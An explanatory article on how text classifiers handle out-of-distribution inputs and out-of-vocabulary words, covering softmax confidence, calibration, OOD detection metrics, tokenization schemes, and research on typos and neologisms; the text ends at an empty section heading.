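# Out-of-distribution inputs and unseen vocabulary in text classifiers: how they cause silent errors

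## How a text classifier works and what counts as unfamiliar input

A text classifier is a program that takes text and returns one label from a fixed list. Spam filters, comment-moderation tools and systems that sort customer messages all work this way. Developers usually build a classifier by machine learning. They collect texts that people have already labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its labels match the human ones on most of those texts. The classifier then runs on text that nobody has labelled.

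A standard classifier returns a label for any input, including a message in a language absent from its training data, a request its developers never planned for, or a string of random letters. These labels have the same format as correct ones. Researchers call unfamiliar text like this *out-of-distribution* (OOD) and call text from the same source as the training data *in-distribution* (ID).

### From message to label

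An imaginary online shop sends each customer email to its billing, delivery or returns team. Staff have labelled several thousand old emails with the team that dealt with them, and developers have trained a classifier on those labelled emails. A customer then writes, "My parcel has not arrived".

Hugging Face, whose software many developers use to run such models, divides the work into preprocessing, a pass through the model, and postprocessing in its course page *Behind the pipeline*. In preprocessing, a tokenizer cuts the text into *tokens*, here the five words of the message. Many tokenizers also split rare words into smaller pieces. Each token has a number in the *vocabulary*, a list that the developers fix before training.

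The model then replaces each token with its *embedding*, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. The embeddings are stored in a table with one row per vocabulary entry, so "parcel" starts out as the same row in every message. Further layers combine the five rows into a single vector for the whole message. A simple model averages them. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes them through many layers that change each token's vector according to the tokens around it. Finally, the model computes a raw score for each label, called a *logit*, as a weighted sum of the numbers in the message vector.

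Postprocessing turns the logits into probabilities with the *softmax* function. For logits z₁ to zₙ, the probability of label k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Suppose the logits for the parcel message are 4.0 for delivery, 0.5 for billing and 0.2 for returns.

| Label | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 4.0 | 54.60 | 0.950 |
| Billing | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.029 |
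| Returns | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.021 |
| Sum | | 57.47 | 1.000 |

The classifier returns the label with the highest probability, delivery, and that probability, 0.95, is its *confidence*. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that, because of the exponential, modest changes in the logits can change the probabilities substantially. Cutting the delivery logit from 4.0 to 2.0 lowers the confidence to 0.72. Adding the same amount to all three logits changes nothing, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The three probabilities sum to 1 for any message, so none is left for "none of these".

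The formula does not guarantee that labels given a confidence of 0.95 are right 95% of the time. *Calibration* is the agreement between confidence and the actual share of right answers, and developers have to measure it on labelled data.

### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

Statisticians treat the shop's labelled emails as draws from a probability distribution p(x, y), where x is a text and y its correct label. The distribution describes how often each kind of message occurs with each label in the stream the emails came from. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Udit Arora, William Huang and He He, 2021) defines OOD detection as deciding whether a new input is a draw from p(x, y). An input from a different distribution is OOD.

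"Distribution" here means the distribution of the classifier's own training data. Many classifiers start from a language model already trained on a large part of the web, which almost certainly included many complaints about loyalty points. A message about loyalty points is still OOD for the shop's router if the router's training emails came from a stream with no such messages.

Text can depart from the training distribution in two main ways. In *background shift*, the topic, style or source changes but the labels still apply. If the shop adds a chat window and a customer types "yo where's my stuff, said tuesday", the style is new but the message still belongs to delivery. In *semantic shift*, the features that determine the label change, typically because the input belongs to a class absent from training. An email in the usual style that reads "Please delete my account" is an example, because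 none of the router's three labels is right. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the model cannot label such inputs correctly.

Arora and colleagues give the distinction a mathematical form. They split the representation of a text into semantic features φₛ and background features φ_b, and assume that

p(φ_b | y) = p(φ_b), while p(φₛ | y) ≠ p(φₛ).

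Knowing that an email belongs to the returns category doesn't change how likely it is to open with "Dear Sir", but it makes "send back" far more likely. Arora and colleagues give the examples of film reviews versus book reviews, where "movie" is replaced by "book" but the words of praise stay the same, and a flight-booking system that receives a request for meal vouchers. They call the clean split a simplification, since writing style can also depend on the category. Customers with billing disputes, for example, may write more formally than customers with a lost parcel. Both shifts can also occur together, as when someone types "delete my acc pls" into the new chat window, and Arora and colleagues then classify the input by the more prominent shift.

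Background shift is close to what much of the literature calls *covariate shift*, which *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines as a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), that leaves P(Y | X), the distribution of labels given an input, unchanged. That survey counts test data as OOD whenever the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs from training. By this definition, the shop would create OOD data if it moved refund questions from the billing team to the returns team, even if customers' messages stayed the same. Inspecting the text could not reveal this change. Most research on detection focuses on new classes instead, and *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) says that most work in the field takes "distribution" to mean the distribution of labels.

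Familiar text can also become unfamiliar input. Some classifiers get their embeddings from a separate model, and when that model changes, the same message produces a different vector. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) simulated such updates by adding drift to the embeddings used by safety classifiers. At the largest drift tested, only 36% of the high-confidence predictions were correct.

The definition is exact, but nobody can observe the true distribution behind a set of emails. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that the boundary is therefore ambiguous, and that only the training examples themselves are indisputably ID. They brightened the photographs in a standard image test in steps. The classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%, with no obvious point at which the pictures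 stopped being ID. A shop whose customers gradually shift from formal email to chat style over two years would have the same trouble naming the date when their messages stopped being ID.

To work around this, researchers use a dataset's held-out test set as a stand-in for ID text, and either another dataset or classes removed before training as a stand-in for OOD text. Hendrycks and Gimpel, for example, trained a topic classifier on 15 discussion groups from the 20 Newsgroups dataset and used the other five as OOD. Results on OOD detection always depend on which data researchers choose as ID and OOD.

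### Unknown words and unknown requests

An *out-of-vocabulary* (OOV) word is a word that is not in the classifier's vocabulary. The tokenizer must either split it into smaller pieces that are in the vocabulary or replace it with a placeholder called the *unknown token*.

OOV words are a normal part of language. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, by which the r-th most common word has a probability proportional to 1/r, so a few words make up much of any text and an enormous number of words are rare. Hockenmaier, in lecture notes for a University of Illinois course on language processing, draws the consequence that any text will contain some words nobody has met in the training data. If the shop's customers have always mentioned products by name, and new products appear all the time, then an email with a fresh product name is just what the training distribution would produce. It contains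 an OOV word and is ID. (A new range that changes what most customers write about would be a background shift.)

The opposite case is the more troublesome one, because the words give no warning. "Please delete my account" may consist entirely of words that occur in the training emails. With "Zyntra" as an invented product name, all four combinations are possible:

| | Every word in the vocabulary | One word missing from it |
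|---|---|---|
| Familiar request (ID) | "My parcel has not arrived" | "My Zyntra has not arrived" |
| Unknown kind of request (OOD) | "Please delete my account" | "Can a Zyntra heat two rooms?" |

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) gives a real example of this. It describes a dataset of 22,500 requests to a digital assistant covering 150 intents (the actions users want), plus 1,200 requests that match none of them. Crowd workers wrote both sets through the same kinds of task, so the styles are similar. "Send a text to mom saying i'm on my way" matches one of the 150 intents, but "Create a contact labeled mom" doesn't. A check for unknown words would not flag the second request, because none of its words looks out of place.

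### Silent errors

Suppose the router assigns "Please delete my account" to billing with a confidence of 0.93. The message joins the billing queue, and its log entry looks ordinary. This is a *silent error*, a wrong label returned in the normal way, with no signal that would make anyone check it.

A crash is a visible failure. If a corrupted file stops the tokenizer, the program halts and an engineer gets an error report. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) write that people hope well-designed software will warn them about unexpected inputs, but that machine-learning systems "tend to fail silently".

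Whether a wrong answer with low confidence is silent depends on the surrounding system as well as on the classifier. With logits of 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9, the router would return its top label at a confidence of only 0.37. If the shop sends every message below a threshold such as 0.6 to a person, somebody catches the mistake. If the software passes on the label without the confidence score, the error is silent. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, define a silent failure as an incorrect prediction with a high confidence score, and a false alarm as a correct prediction with a low one. They show a medical image, from a clinic outside the training data, that a classifier got wrong. Its softmax score was low, which would have exposed the error, but another method of scoring confidence gave the same wrong prediction a high score.

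Good calibration does not remove the problem, as Bungert and colleagues also note. If a perfectly calibrated classifier returns 1,000 labels at a confidence of 0.95, about 50 of them are wrong, and nothing identifies them.

A classifier can still label OOD input correctly. Arora and colleagues trained a classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews, then ran it on Yelp reviews of businesses, all of which were OOD. It was right on 93.8% of the film reviews and 94.4% of the Yelp reviews. Under semantic shift, however, no label is correct unless the list includes one for "none of these".

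Even such an entry may go largely unused. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification*, tested something close to the shop's router on 762 customer utterances from real calls. Their "decision models" choose from a list of answers supplied with each question and give a probability for every option. The list included "no intent", the right answer for 144 of the utterances. A model called JEV labelled 92.1% of the other utterances correctly but chose "no intent" for only 21.5% of the 144, while another model, Gemini-Decision-1, chose it for 86.8%. When JEV gave its answer a probability of at least 0.9, it was correct 97.1% of the time. A company that accepted these confident answers unchecked would have missed all 14 errors among them. In 12 of the 14, JEV had assigned a listed intent to an utterance that matched none of them.

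### Detecting unfamiliar text and labelling it correctly

When the chat messages start to arrive, the shop could want its router to assign the right label despite the new style, or to flag the text as unusual. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, separate these aims. They say a model should generalize to OOD examples whenever possible, and should detect those that belong to no known class so that the system can abstain or fall back on something safer. The router should ideally label "yo where's my stuff" as delivery, because the customer is waiting and a flag would be less useful. "Please delete my account" fits none of the router's classes, so a flag is the only useful output.

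*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) defines detection in terms of new classes. The training data has K labels and the test data has K + 1, with the extra label covering every input that fits none of the others. Methods for labelling familiar classes in new styles have other names, chiefly domain generalization and, where developers have unlabelled samples of the new text, domain adaptation.

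Detecting OOD input also differs from detecting mistakes. Guérin and colleagues define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct, and argue that a safety monitor should reject any input outside that set, whether it is OOD or not. The film-review classifier's results support this argument. A perfect OOD detector would reject every Yelp review, although the classifier labeled 94.4% of them correctly, and would accept every film review, including the 6.2% it mislabeled.

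That is a strong case for judging monitors by the errors they prevent, at least where safety is the aim. OOD detection is still useful, because a model's scope changes every time its developers retrain it, and a shop may want to know about new kinds of request for their own sake. Larson and colleagues recommend identifying out-of-scope requests partly because they suggest what a system could support next.

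### AUROC and FPR95

Most detectors compute an *OOD score* for each input and compare it with a threshold. The simplest score is 1 minus confidence, which puts the parcel message at 0.05. Here are made-up scores for 20 ID messages and five OOD ones:

| Messages | OOD score (higher means more unusual) |
|---|---|
| 20 ID | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on up to 0.16 (sixteen messages), then 0.22, 0.25, 0.35, 0.60 |
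| 5 OOD | 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 |

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random ID input. The table has 20 ID messages and 5 OOD messages, which make 100 pairs. The OOD message at 0.20 scores above 16 of the ID messages, the one at 0.30 above 18, those at 0.45 and 0.55 above 19 each, and the one at 0.65 above all 20. The detector therefore ranks 92 of the 100 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.92. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector tends to rank OOD inputs as more normal than ID inputs.

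AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a shop has to pick one. *FPR95* is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. "FPR" stands for false positive rate, where "positive" means accepted as ID, as in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and much later work. In the example, 95% of 20 is 19, so the detector must accept everything up to 0.35, including the OOD messages at 0.20 and 0.30. Two out of five is an FPR95 of 40%, which sounds much worse than the AUROC of 0.92 for the same 25 scores. Lower is better, and random guessing gives 95%.

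Neither number depends on how common OOD messages are, but the mix of messages the reviewer sees does. If the shop receives 2,000 messages a day and 100 are OOD, this detector stops 60 of the 100 and lets 40 through. It also stops 5% of the 1,900 ordinary messages, which is 95, so 95 of the 155 messages sent to the reviewer are routine. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is not ideal when the two groups differ greatly in size, and they also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which takes the proportions into account.

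Some papers, including those by Hendrycks and colleagues and Arora and colleagues, report the reverse of FPR95. Their measure, *FAR95* (the false alarm rate at 95% recall), is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs. With only five OOD messages, catching 95% means catching all five, so the detector must flag everything scoring 0.20 or higher. That includes four of the 20 ID messages, so FAR95 is 20%, whereas FPR95 is 40% for the same detector and scores. Both names contain "95" and lower is better for both, so a reader who compares detectors across papers has to check whether the 95% refers to ID or OOD inputs. AUROC avoids this problem because it stays the same when the two groups swap roles and the sign of the scores is reversed.

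## What happens to words the vocabulary does not contain

Customers keep using words that are not in a classifier's vocabulary, and the classifier still has to turn them into numbers. Depending on how it encodes text, it may skip an unseen word, replace it with a placeholder, split it into smaller pieces that are in the vocabulary, or encode it as characters or bytes. The table shows what each encoding does to "human natuee", a typo for "human nature".

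| Encoding | What the model receives for "natuee" | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Nothing | The word and any trace of it |
| Unknown token | A placeholder that stands for every unseen word | Which word it was |
| Word pieces | "nat", "##ue", "##e" | The learned embedding of "nature" |
| Characters or bytes | Six letters, each with its own number | No text, but the model has to assemble the word itself |

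### Word counts

The simplest text classifiers ignore word order. Such a *bag-of-words* model holds one weight for each word in its vocabulary. It adds up the weights of the words in a message, then adds a constant, the *bias*, which is the same for every message. Suppose the imaginary shop uses one to sort product reviews into positive and negative. With only two labels, the softmax function reduces to

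P(positive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

where s is the total score. A score of 0 gives 50%, and higher scores bring the probability closer to 100%.

A customer writes "new update bricked phone", meaning that a software update has made the phone unusable. The word "bricked" does not appear in the training reviews, so the classifier skips it. The last column shows what the score would have been if the word had appeared in those reviews and received a strongly negative weight.

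| | "bricked" unseen | "bricked" known |
|---|---|---|
| new | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| update | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| bricked | skipped | −2.5 |
| phone | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| bias | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Score s | 1.0 | −1.5 |
| P(positive) | 73% | 18% |

The classifier labels a complaint about a dead phone as a positive review. It gives exactly the same output for "new update phone", so no later calculation on the score or confidence can distinguish the two messages.

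If every word in a message is unseen, the score is just the bias. Here the bias is 0.1, so the classifier gives any such message a 52% probability of being positive and labels it "positive", even if it is a complaint in Welsh. A larger bias would raise that probability without any evidence from the message. If four in five training reviews were positive, training could well push the bias towards 1.4, and every message made only of unseen words would then get a probability of 80%.

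Skipping a word often does no harm. A classifier can still file "My Zyntra has not arrived" under delivery without the product name. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, mention early research in which misspellings hardly mattered when classifiers sorted carefully edited documents by topic. A long article about football contains dozens of football words, so its topic is still clear if one is skipped. Skipping a word matters more in a four-word review, especially if it is the only word that expresses an opinion.

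### One placeholder for every unseen word

Neural networks that read whole words in order usually keep one extra row in the embedding table for the unknown token. This token marks the position of each unknown word, but "bricked" and "unputdownable" get the same vector if neither is in the vocabulary.

The unknown token's embedding has to be learned like any other. If the token never occurs in the training text, its embedding keeps its random initial values. Developers therefore often remove the rarest training words from the vocabulary, so that the unknown token replaces them in the text and its embedding gets trained. The resulting embedding reflects whatever those rare words have in common, which may be very little.

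Miyajiwala, Ladkat and colleagues (2022), in *On Sensitivity of Deep Learning Based Text Classification Algorithms*, measured what happens when the placeholder appears far more often than it did in training. They removed punctuation and *stop words* (very common words such as "the" and "of") from BBC News articles, trained networks to sort the articles into five topics, and then tested the networks on articles with nothing removed. In one version of the experiment, the removed items had no vocabulary entries, so the placeholder replaced 87,433 of the 183,377 test tokens. In the other version, each of those items had its own entry.

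| Network (fixed word embeddings) | Extra words become unknown tokens | Extra words keep their own entries |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, which reads word by word and carries a summary forward | 95.7% → 66.0% | 94.8% → 88.5% |
| CNN, which looks for short patterns of neighbouring words | 97.4% → 86.8% | 96.2% → 95.0% |

Each cell gives accuracy on articles cleaned like the training text, then accuracy on uncleaned articles. Stop words carry almost no information about whether an article concerns sport or politics, so the loss of that information cannot explain a 30-point drop. The placeholder itself caused the LSTM's errors, because it had stood for an occasional rare word in training and now filled nearly every second position.

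Few real inputs are that extreme. When Miyajiwala and colleagues kept stop words in the training text and removed only things like punctuation, about 6% of the test tokens became unknown, and the same kind of LSTM's score fell from 95.6% to 91.5%.

### Word pieces

Most newer models break unseen words into smaller units. BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018 and on which developers have built a great many classifiers, uses a method called WordPiece. Its vocabulary holds whole words and fragments, and a fragment that continues a word starts with "##". The tokenizer always takes the longest entry that matches the start of what remains. Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, give "natuee" as an example:

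1. "natuee" has no entry. The tokenizer drops letters from the end until it finds one that does, "nat".
2. "uee" remains. There is no "##uee", but there is a "##ue".
3. "e" remains, and "##e" has an entry.

The rule often works well for ordinary words. "Communicates" becomes "communicate" and "##s", and those two embeddings together come close to the meaning of the whole word. But "nat" has its own meaning (a supporter of national independence), and "nat", "##ue" and "##e" together do not mean "nature". In the same sentence "rathee", for "rather", became "rat" and "##hee", because the rule matches letters without regard to which split makes sense.

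Small spelling errors can have very different effects on how a word is split. *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) shows "robustnesss", with an extra s, splitting into "robust", "##ness" and "##s", which keeps the useful parts intact. "Inspird" splits into "ins", "##pi" and "##rd", which shares no tokens with "inspire". One of the misspellings in Kumar and colleagues' example, "abd" for "and", has its own vocabulary entry, so it is treated as a different known word. None of these errors produces an unknown token, so a developer who logs unknown tokens to find out how often customers use unfamiliar words would miss them all.

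WordPiece falls back on the unknown token when it has no pieces for the characters in a word. This is rare in English and normal in some other languages. In *UNKs Everywhere*, Pfeiffer, Vulić and colleagues (2020) examined multilingual BERT, a version of the model trained on text in about a hundred languages. For each language, they took a vocabulary built from text in that language alone and measured the share of entries that multilingual BERT could not put together from its own pieces. The share was 1% for Arabic and 2% for Hindi, but 66% for Tibetan, 75% for Sinhala, 79% for Khmer, 85% for Divehi and 86% for Amharic. The last five languages use scripts absent from multilingual BERT's training text.

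Such a model could convert an Amharic complaint and an Amharic thank-you note of similar length into nearly the same row of placeholders, and a classifier built on it would still label both. Across languages, Pfeiffer and colleagues found a correlation of −0.80 between the share of unknown tokens and the model's score at finding names in text. This correlation doesn't isolate the effect of the unknown tokens, because the model also had no training in the languages with the most of them and could have made little use of even perfect tokens.

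### Characters and bytes

A model can avoid unknown tokens altogether if its vocabulary includes all 256 possible bytes. Computers store text as bytes, so this vocabulary can represent any message in any script. It may still lack "bricked" as a whole word, but the model receives every letter of it.

Splitting text into single bytes makes inputs very long, so most current language models combine bytes with *byte-pair encoding* (BPE). BPE starts with single characters or bytes, finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, and adds the merged pair to the vocabulary. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. In English text, "t" and "h" might merge early into "th", and "th" and "e" later into "the". Frequent words end up as one token, while rare words stay in pieces. The tokenizer applies the merges to new text in the order it learned them.

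What counts as frequent depends on the sample, and the samples are mostly in English and other languages with Latin letters. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) ran the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on the same texts in 111 languages. Odia, spoken by tens of millions of people in eastern India, needed about ten times as many tokens as English, although the texts had similar numbers of characters. Hindi needed more than four times as many. Script mattered more than the amount of text available in a language. The tokenizer split Odia and Burmese, which Qwen3 officially supports, more heavily than Māori, which is unsupported but uses Latin letters.

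Splitting words into many tokens makes a model slower and, because companies charge by the token, more expensive to run. It can also cause silent errors, because a classifier that cuts off long inputs still returns a label in the usual format. For example, if a classifier reads at most 512 tokens, a 100-token English message fits, but its Odia translation, at about 1,000 tokens, loses nearly half its text.

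The layers of a large model can partly reassemble a word that the tokenizer has split. Mehta and colleagues tested for this by inserting the internal vector at one word piece into a prompt designed to make the model repeat whatever the vector represents. The tokenizer splits the name "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". The model produced "Lay" from the vector after the first layer and the full name from the vector after the fifth. A model that can reassemble a word this way has, in effect, a larger vocabulary than its tokenizer. It presumably learned to do this by seeing the same pieces together many times, which is less likely to have happened for a new product name or an unusual typo.

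### What misspellings did to BERT

Misspellings are the easiest kind of unseen word to study, because researchers can add them to text whose correct label they already know. Sperduti and Moreo's survey distinguishes these synthetic misspellings from those people produce naturally, and notes that some natural ones are deliberate. Spammers misspell words to get past filters, and a reviewer may type "woooow" for emphasis. The experiments below mostly use synthetic typing errors.

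Kumar and colleagues replaced a fixed percentage of characters with those on neighbouring keys, then trained and tested BERT on the altered text. For IMDB and SST-2, the model labels film reviews as positive or negative, and its score is F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. For STS-B, the model rates how similar two sentences are, and its score is the correlation with human ratings.

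| Characters changed | IMDB | SST-2 | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 5% | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 15% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

If 5% of characters are wrong, about 23% of five-letter words contain at least one error. BERT's scores fell even though the training reviews had as many errors as the test reviews, which made the misspelled text in-distribution. Scores also fell on the IMDB reviews, despite their being much longer than the single sentences of SST-2. A possible reason the extra length didn't help is that misspelled words take up more tokens, which pushes the end of a long review past BERT's limit of 512.

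In the same experiment, Kumar and colleagues replaced WordPiece with a tokenizer that splits only at spaces, so every misspelled word became an unknown token. With 5% of characters changed, the STS-B score was 0.59, compared with 0.75 with WordPiece. Splitting misspelled words into bad pieces therefore worked better than replacing them with the unknown token, at least for a model originally trained on word pieces.

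Sun and colleagues trained BERT on clean SST-2 sentences and added typos only to the test sentences. They found that the damage depended heavily on which word contained the typo. They identified the most important words by computing how strongly the model's error responded to small changes in each word's embedding.

| Typos per sentence | In the most influential words | In random words | In the least influential words |
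|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| 1 | 69.0% | 86.1% | 91.7% |
| 5 | 53.6% | 60.8% | 87.2% |
| 10 | 53.0% | 39.3% | 83.9% |

One typo in a random word lowered accuracy by 6.8 points, and one in the most influential word lowered it by 23.9. A customer's accidental typo would probably lower accuracy by less than the middle column shows, because the search procedure that Sun and colleagues describe tries several typos on a chosen word and stops as soon as one changes the label. This search would also explain how accuracy with ten typos could fall to 39.3%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

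They also gave ten people three seconds per sentence to spot typos. With five typos in a sentence, people noticed something wrong in 18.8 sentences on average when the typos were in the most influential words, and in 41.3 when they were in the least influential words. A person skimming messages was therefore least likely to catch the typos that did the most damage to the classifier. Readers stumble over "ut's a charming" because they have seen "it's" so often, but that typo did not change BERT's label for the sentence.

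Sun and colleagues suspected that splitting words into pieces made BERT vulnerable to typos, so they compared it with two older networks that use one vector per word. With one typo in the most influential word, BERT's accuracy fell to 70.3% in this comparison, while that of the older networks fell from about 85% to about 79%. But the typos were chosen to fool BERT, so the older networks faced an easier test. Adding information about characters to one of the older networks improved its accuracy by less than a percentage point.

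### Misspellings in newer models

Newer language models are trained on far more text, including typos, and many developers now use them as classifiers by describing the labels in a prompt. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 openly available models in 12 languages. Their program imitates typing errors on each language's keyboard. For example, it simulates hitting neighbouring keys, and it swaps letters only when different hands would type them. It does not change numbers.

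Classification was fairly robust to typos. When 10% of words had a typo, the Qwen models' average score hardly changed on *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Their average score on mathematical word problems fell from about 40 to about 27 when 70% of words had a typo. Averaged over all tasks, the largest of Google's Gemma models lost 3.7% of its score at the 10% rate, and the smallest lost 9.9%.

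Typos did little harm in English. With 10% typos, the Gemma models scored slightly higher in English than they did on clean text, but their scores fell by 9.4% in Hindi and 11.9% in Russian. The Qwen models' scores fell by 17.5% in Bengali. A company that tests its classifier with English typos may therefore overestimate how well it handles typos in other languages.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, report larger losses on MMLU, a test of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. The task is question answering rather than text classification, although picking one of four answers resembles choosing a label. The researchers altered a set share of the words in each question by swapping two letters, replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key or changing the capitalization.

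| Model | No typos | Typos in 5% of words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% |

GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model from August 2025, lost almost five points even though most of its written reasoning suggested that it had detected the typos.

Llama, an open model from Meta, loses surprisingly much accuracy on MMLU when one word in twenty has a typo, and memorisation may explain part of the loss. MMLU has been on the web for years, so a model may have seen the questions in training, and a typo could stop it from recognising them. Suresh and colleagues repeated the test on MMLU-CF, a version designed to exclude questions that models could have memorised. With typos in 75% of words, Llama's accuracy fell from 53.7% to 46.3%, less than half its loss on MMLU with typos in 5%. GPT-4o mini's fell from 65.3%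 to 59.5%. Typos still reduced accuracy on MMLU-CF, but the results suggest that the MMLU figures overstate the effect of typos on text a model has never seen, which is the kind a classifier usually gets.

Speech recognition produces a more natural kind of error. When Llama answered questions about passages, 60.0% of its answers exactly matched the correct one if it was given the original text, and 49.5% if it was given a speech recogniser's transcript. Classifiers that sort phone calls work on such transcripts.

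### Is the splitting to blame?

The 2020 studies attributed the losses to bad word pieces. Suresh and colleagues tested whether typos still disrupt a model that has no word pieces. They trained a small model from scratch on simple, typo-free children's stories, using one character per token so that a typo changed only one token.

To see the effect inside the model they used a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second, simpler network that rewrites a model's internal vector x as a sum of *features* from a long list. It computes how active each feature is, z = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU turns negative values into zeros, and rebuilds the vector as Dz. Training adjusts W, b and D to make

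‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

as small as possible. The first term penalises poor reconstructions and the second penalises heavy use of features, so a familiar text should need only a few.

As the share of misspelled words rose from none to all, the number of features active in one of the model's middle layers rose almost linearly, by nearly 30%. The text stayed the same length and no word was split differently, so changes to how words are split can't be the only way a typo disturbs a model. In Llama, too, the number of active features grew as accuracy fell. Suresh and colleagues call the extra features spurious, but this correlation does not prove that the features cause the wrong answers.

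Tokens can also change while the meaning stays the same. People type Japanese phonetically in Latin letters, and software converts the result into Japanese characters. The software can produce wide versions of Latin letters and digits, which look almost the same as the ordinary ones but are different characters to a computer. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) simulated several kinds of mistake in 384 multiple-choice questions and tested eleven models on them. Replacing ordinary letters and digits with the wide versions hardly changed accuracy.

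Swapped or wrong keystrokes consistently lowered accuracy. A typist who wants *sanka* ("participation") but hits *sanak* gets a meaningless string of characters, because the conversion software magnifies the slip. Choosing the wrong homophone had little effect, but the researchers drew the homophones from a short prepared list, which limits how much the questions could change. Overall, the models handled unfamiliar tokens better when the original word was easy to recover than when the typo had made it unrecognizable.

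### New words, and old words with new meanings

Spelling correction can't help with a word that is new to the language. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models with Neologisms* (Zheng, Ritter and Xu, 2024) presents NEO-BENCH, a benchmark of 2,505 English words and phrases that became popular around 2020 to 2023. Some name new things, such as "long covid". Others combine existing parts, such as "doomscrolling". The rest are old words with a new meaning, such as "ice" for a petrol or diesel car that occupies a charging space for electric cars.

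Researchers took 100 sentences that contained a new word and made a near-identical copy of each with an ordinary word in its place. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three commercial translation services then translated both versions into Chinese. Human judges rated 67% to 73% of the ordinary sentences as correctly translated, but only 34% to 47% of the sentences with the new word. Because the rest of each sentence stayed the same, this is good evidence that the new word made the difference. However, translation is more demanding than classification, because a translator has to translate every word, while a classifier can sometimes choose the right label without using them all.

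GPT-4 often failed to translate a sentence well even when it understood the new word in it. It passed all three checks of its understanding for 64 of the 100 sentences, but translated only 53% of those 64 well.

Words for new things had the most fragmented tokens. Old words with new meanings have ordinary tokens, but the models tended to define and translate them literally. One model made a similar mistake with "angel shot", a code that customers in some bars use to tell the bartender they are in danger. It described the phrase as a cocktail of whiskey and cream.

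The shop's word-count classifier can fail in the same way. Suppose its training data had included reviews of garden products that praised a "neatly bricked patio". The word "bricked" would then be in the vocabulary, with a weight of perhaps 0.4. "New update bricked phone" would score 1.4 instead of 1.0, and the probability that the review is positive would rise from 73% to 80%. Here a weight learned from the wrong sense of the word does more harm than no weight, and a check for unseen words would not flag "bricked".

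*KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models more recent than those in NEO-BENCH, up to GPT-5.4, on 1,785 Korean words that first appeared in the news between 2020 and 2024. In one task, which is close to text classification, the model assigns a new word to one of 16 categories, such as politics, economy or health. In a variant, it chooses from 43 specialist fields.

| Task | GPT-5.4, word alone | GPT-5.4, with an example of its use | Average of nine models, word alone | Average of nine models, with an example |
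|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 general categories | 53.3% | 62.5% | 37.0% | 50.7% |
| 43 specialist fields | 64.4% | 67.5% | 42.9% | 50.9% |

GPT-5.4 was the best of the nine models, but even with an example sentence it put more than a third of the words in the wrong general category. The sentence helped every model, which is encouraging for classifiers that read whole messages. The models' definitions got worse the more recently a word had appeared, but less so when they had an example sentence.

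When the models had to choose the new word missing from a passage, GPT-5.4 was right 66.2% of the time. The models usually recognised what a passage was about, and most of their wrong choices were plausible words related to the right one. That might be good enough for a classifier with broad labels, but it would cause errors in one that has to tell similar categories apart.

People don't find these words easy either. Linguistics students did better than GPT-5.4 at choosing the missing word and at working out which older words a new one came from, but GPT-5.4 beat the human group as a whole in specialist fields. Lee and colleagues left old words with new meanings out of KoNeoBench because it is hard to establish when a meaning first appeared. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence about how newer models handle these words, which are the hardest to detect from the text.

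### How much of the loss comes from unseen words?

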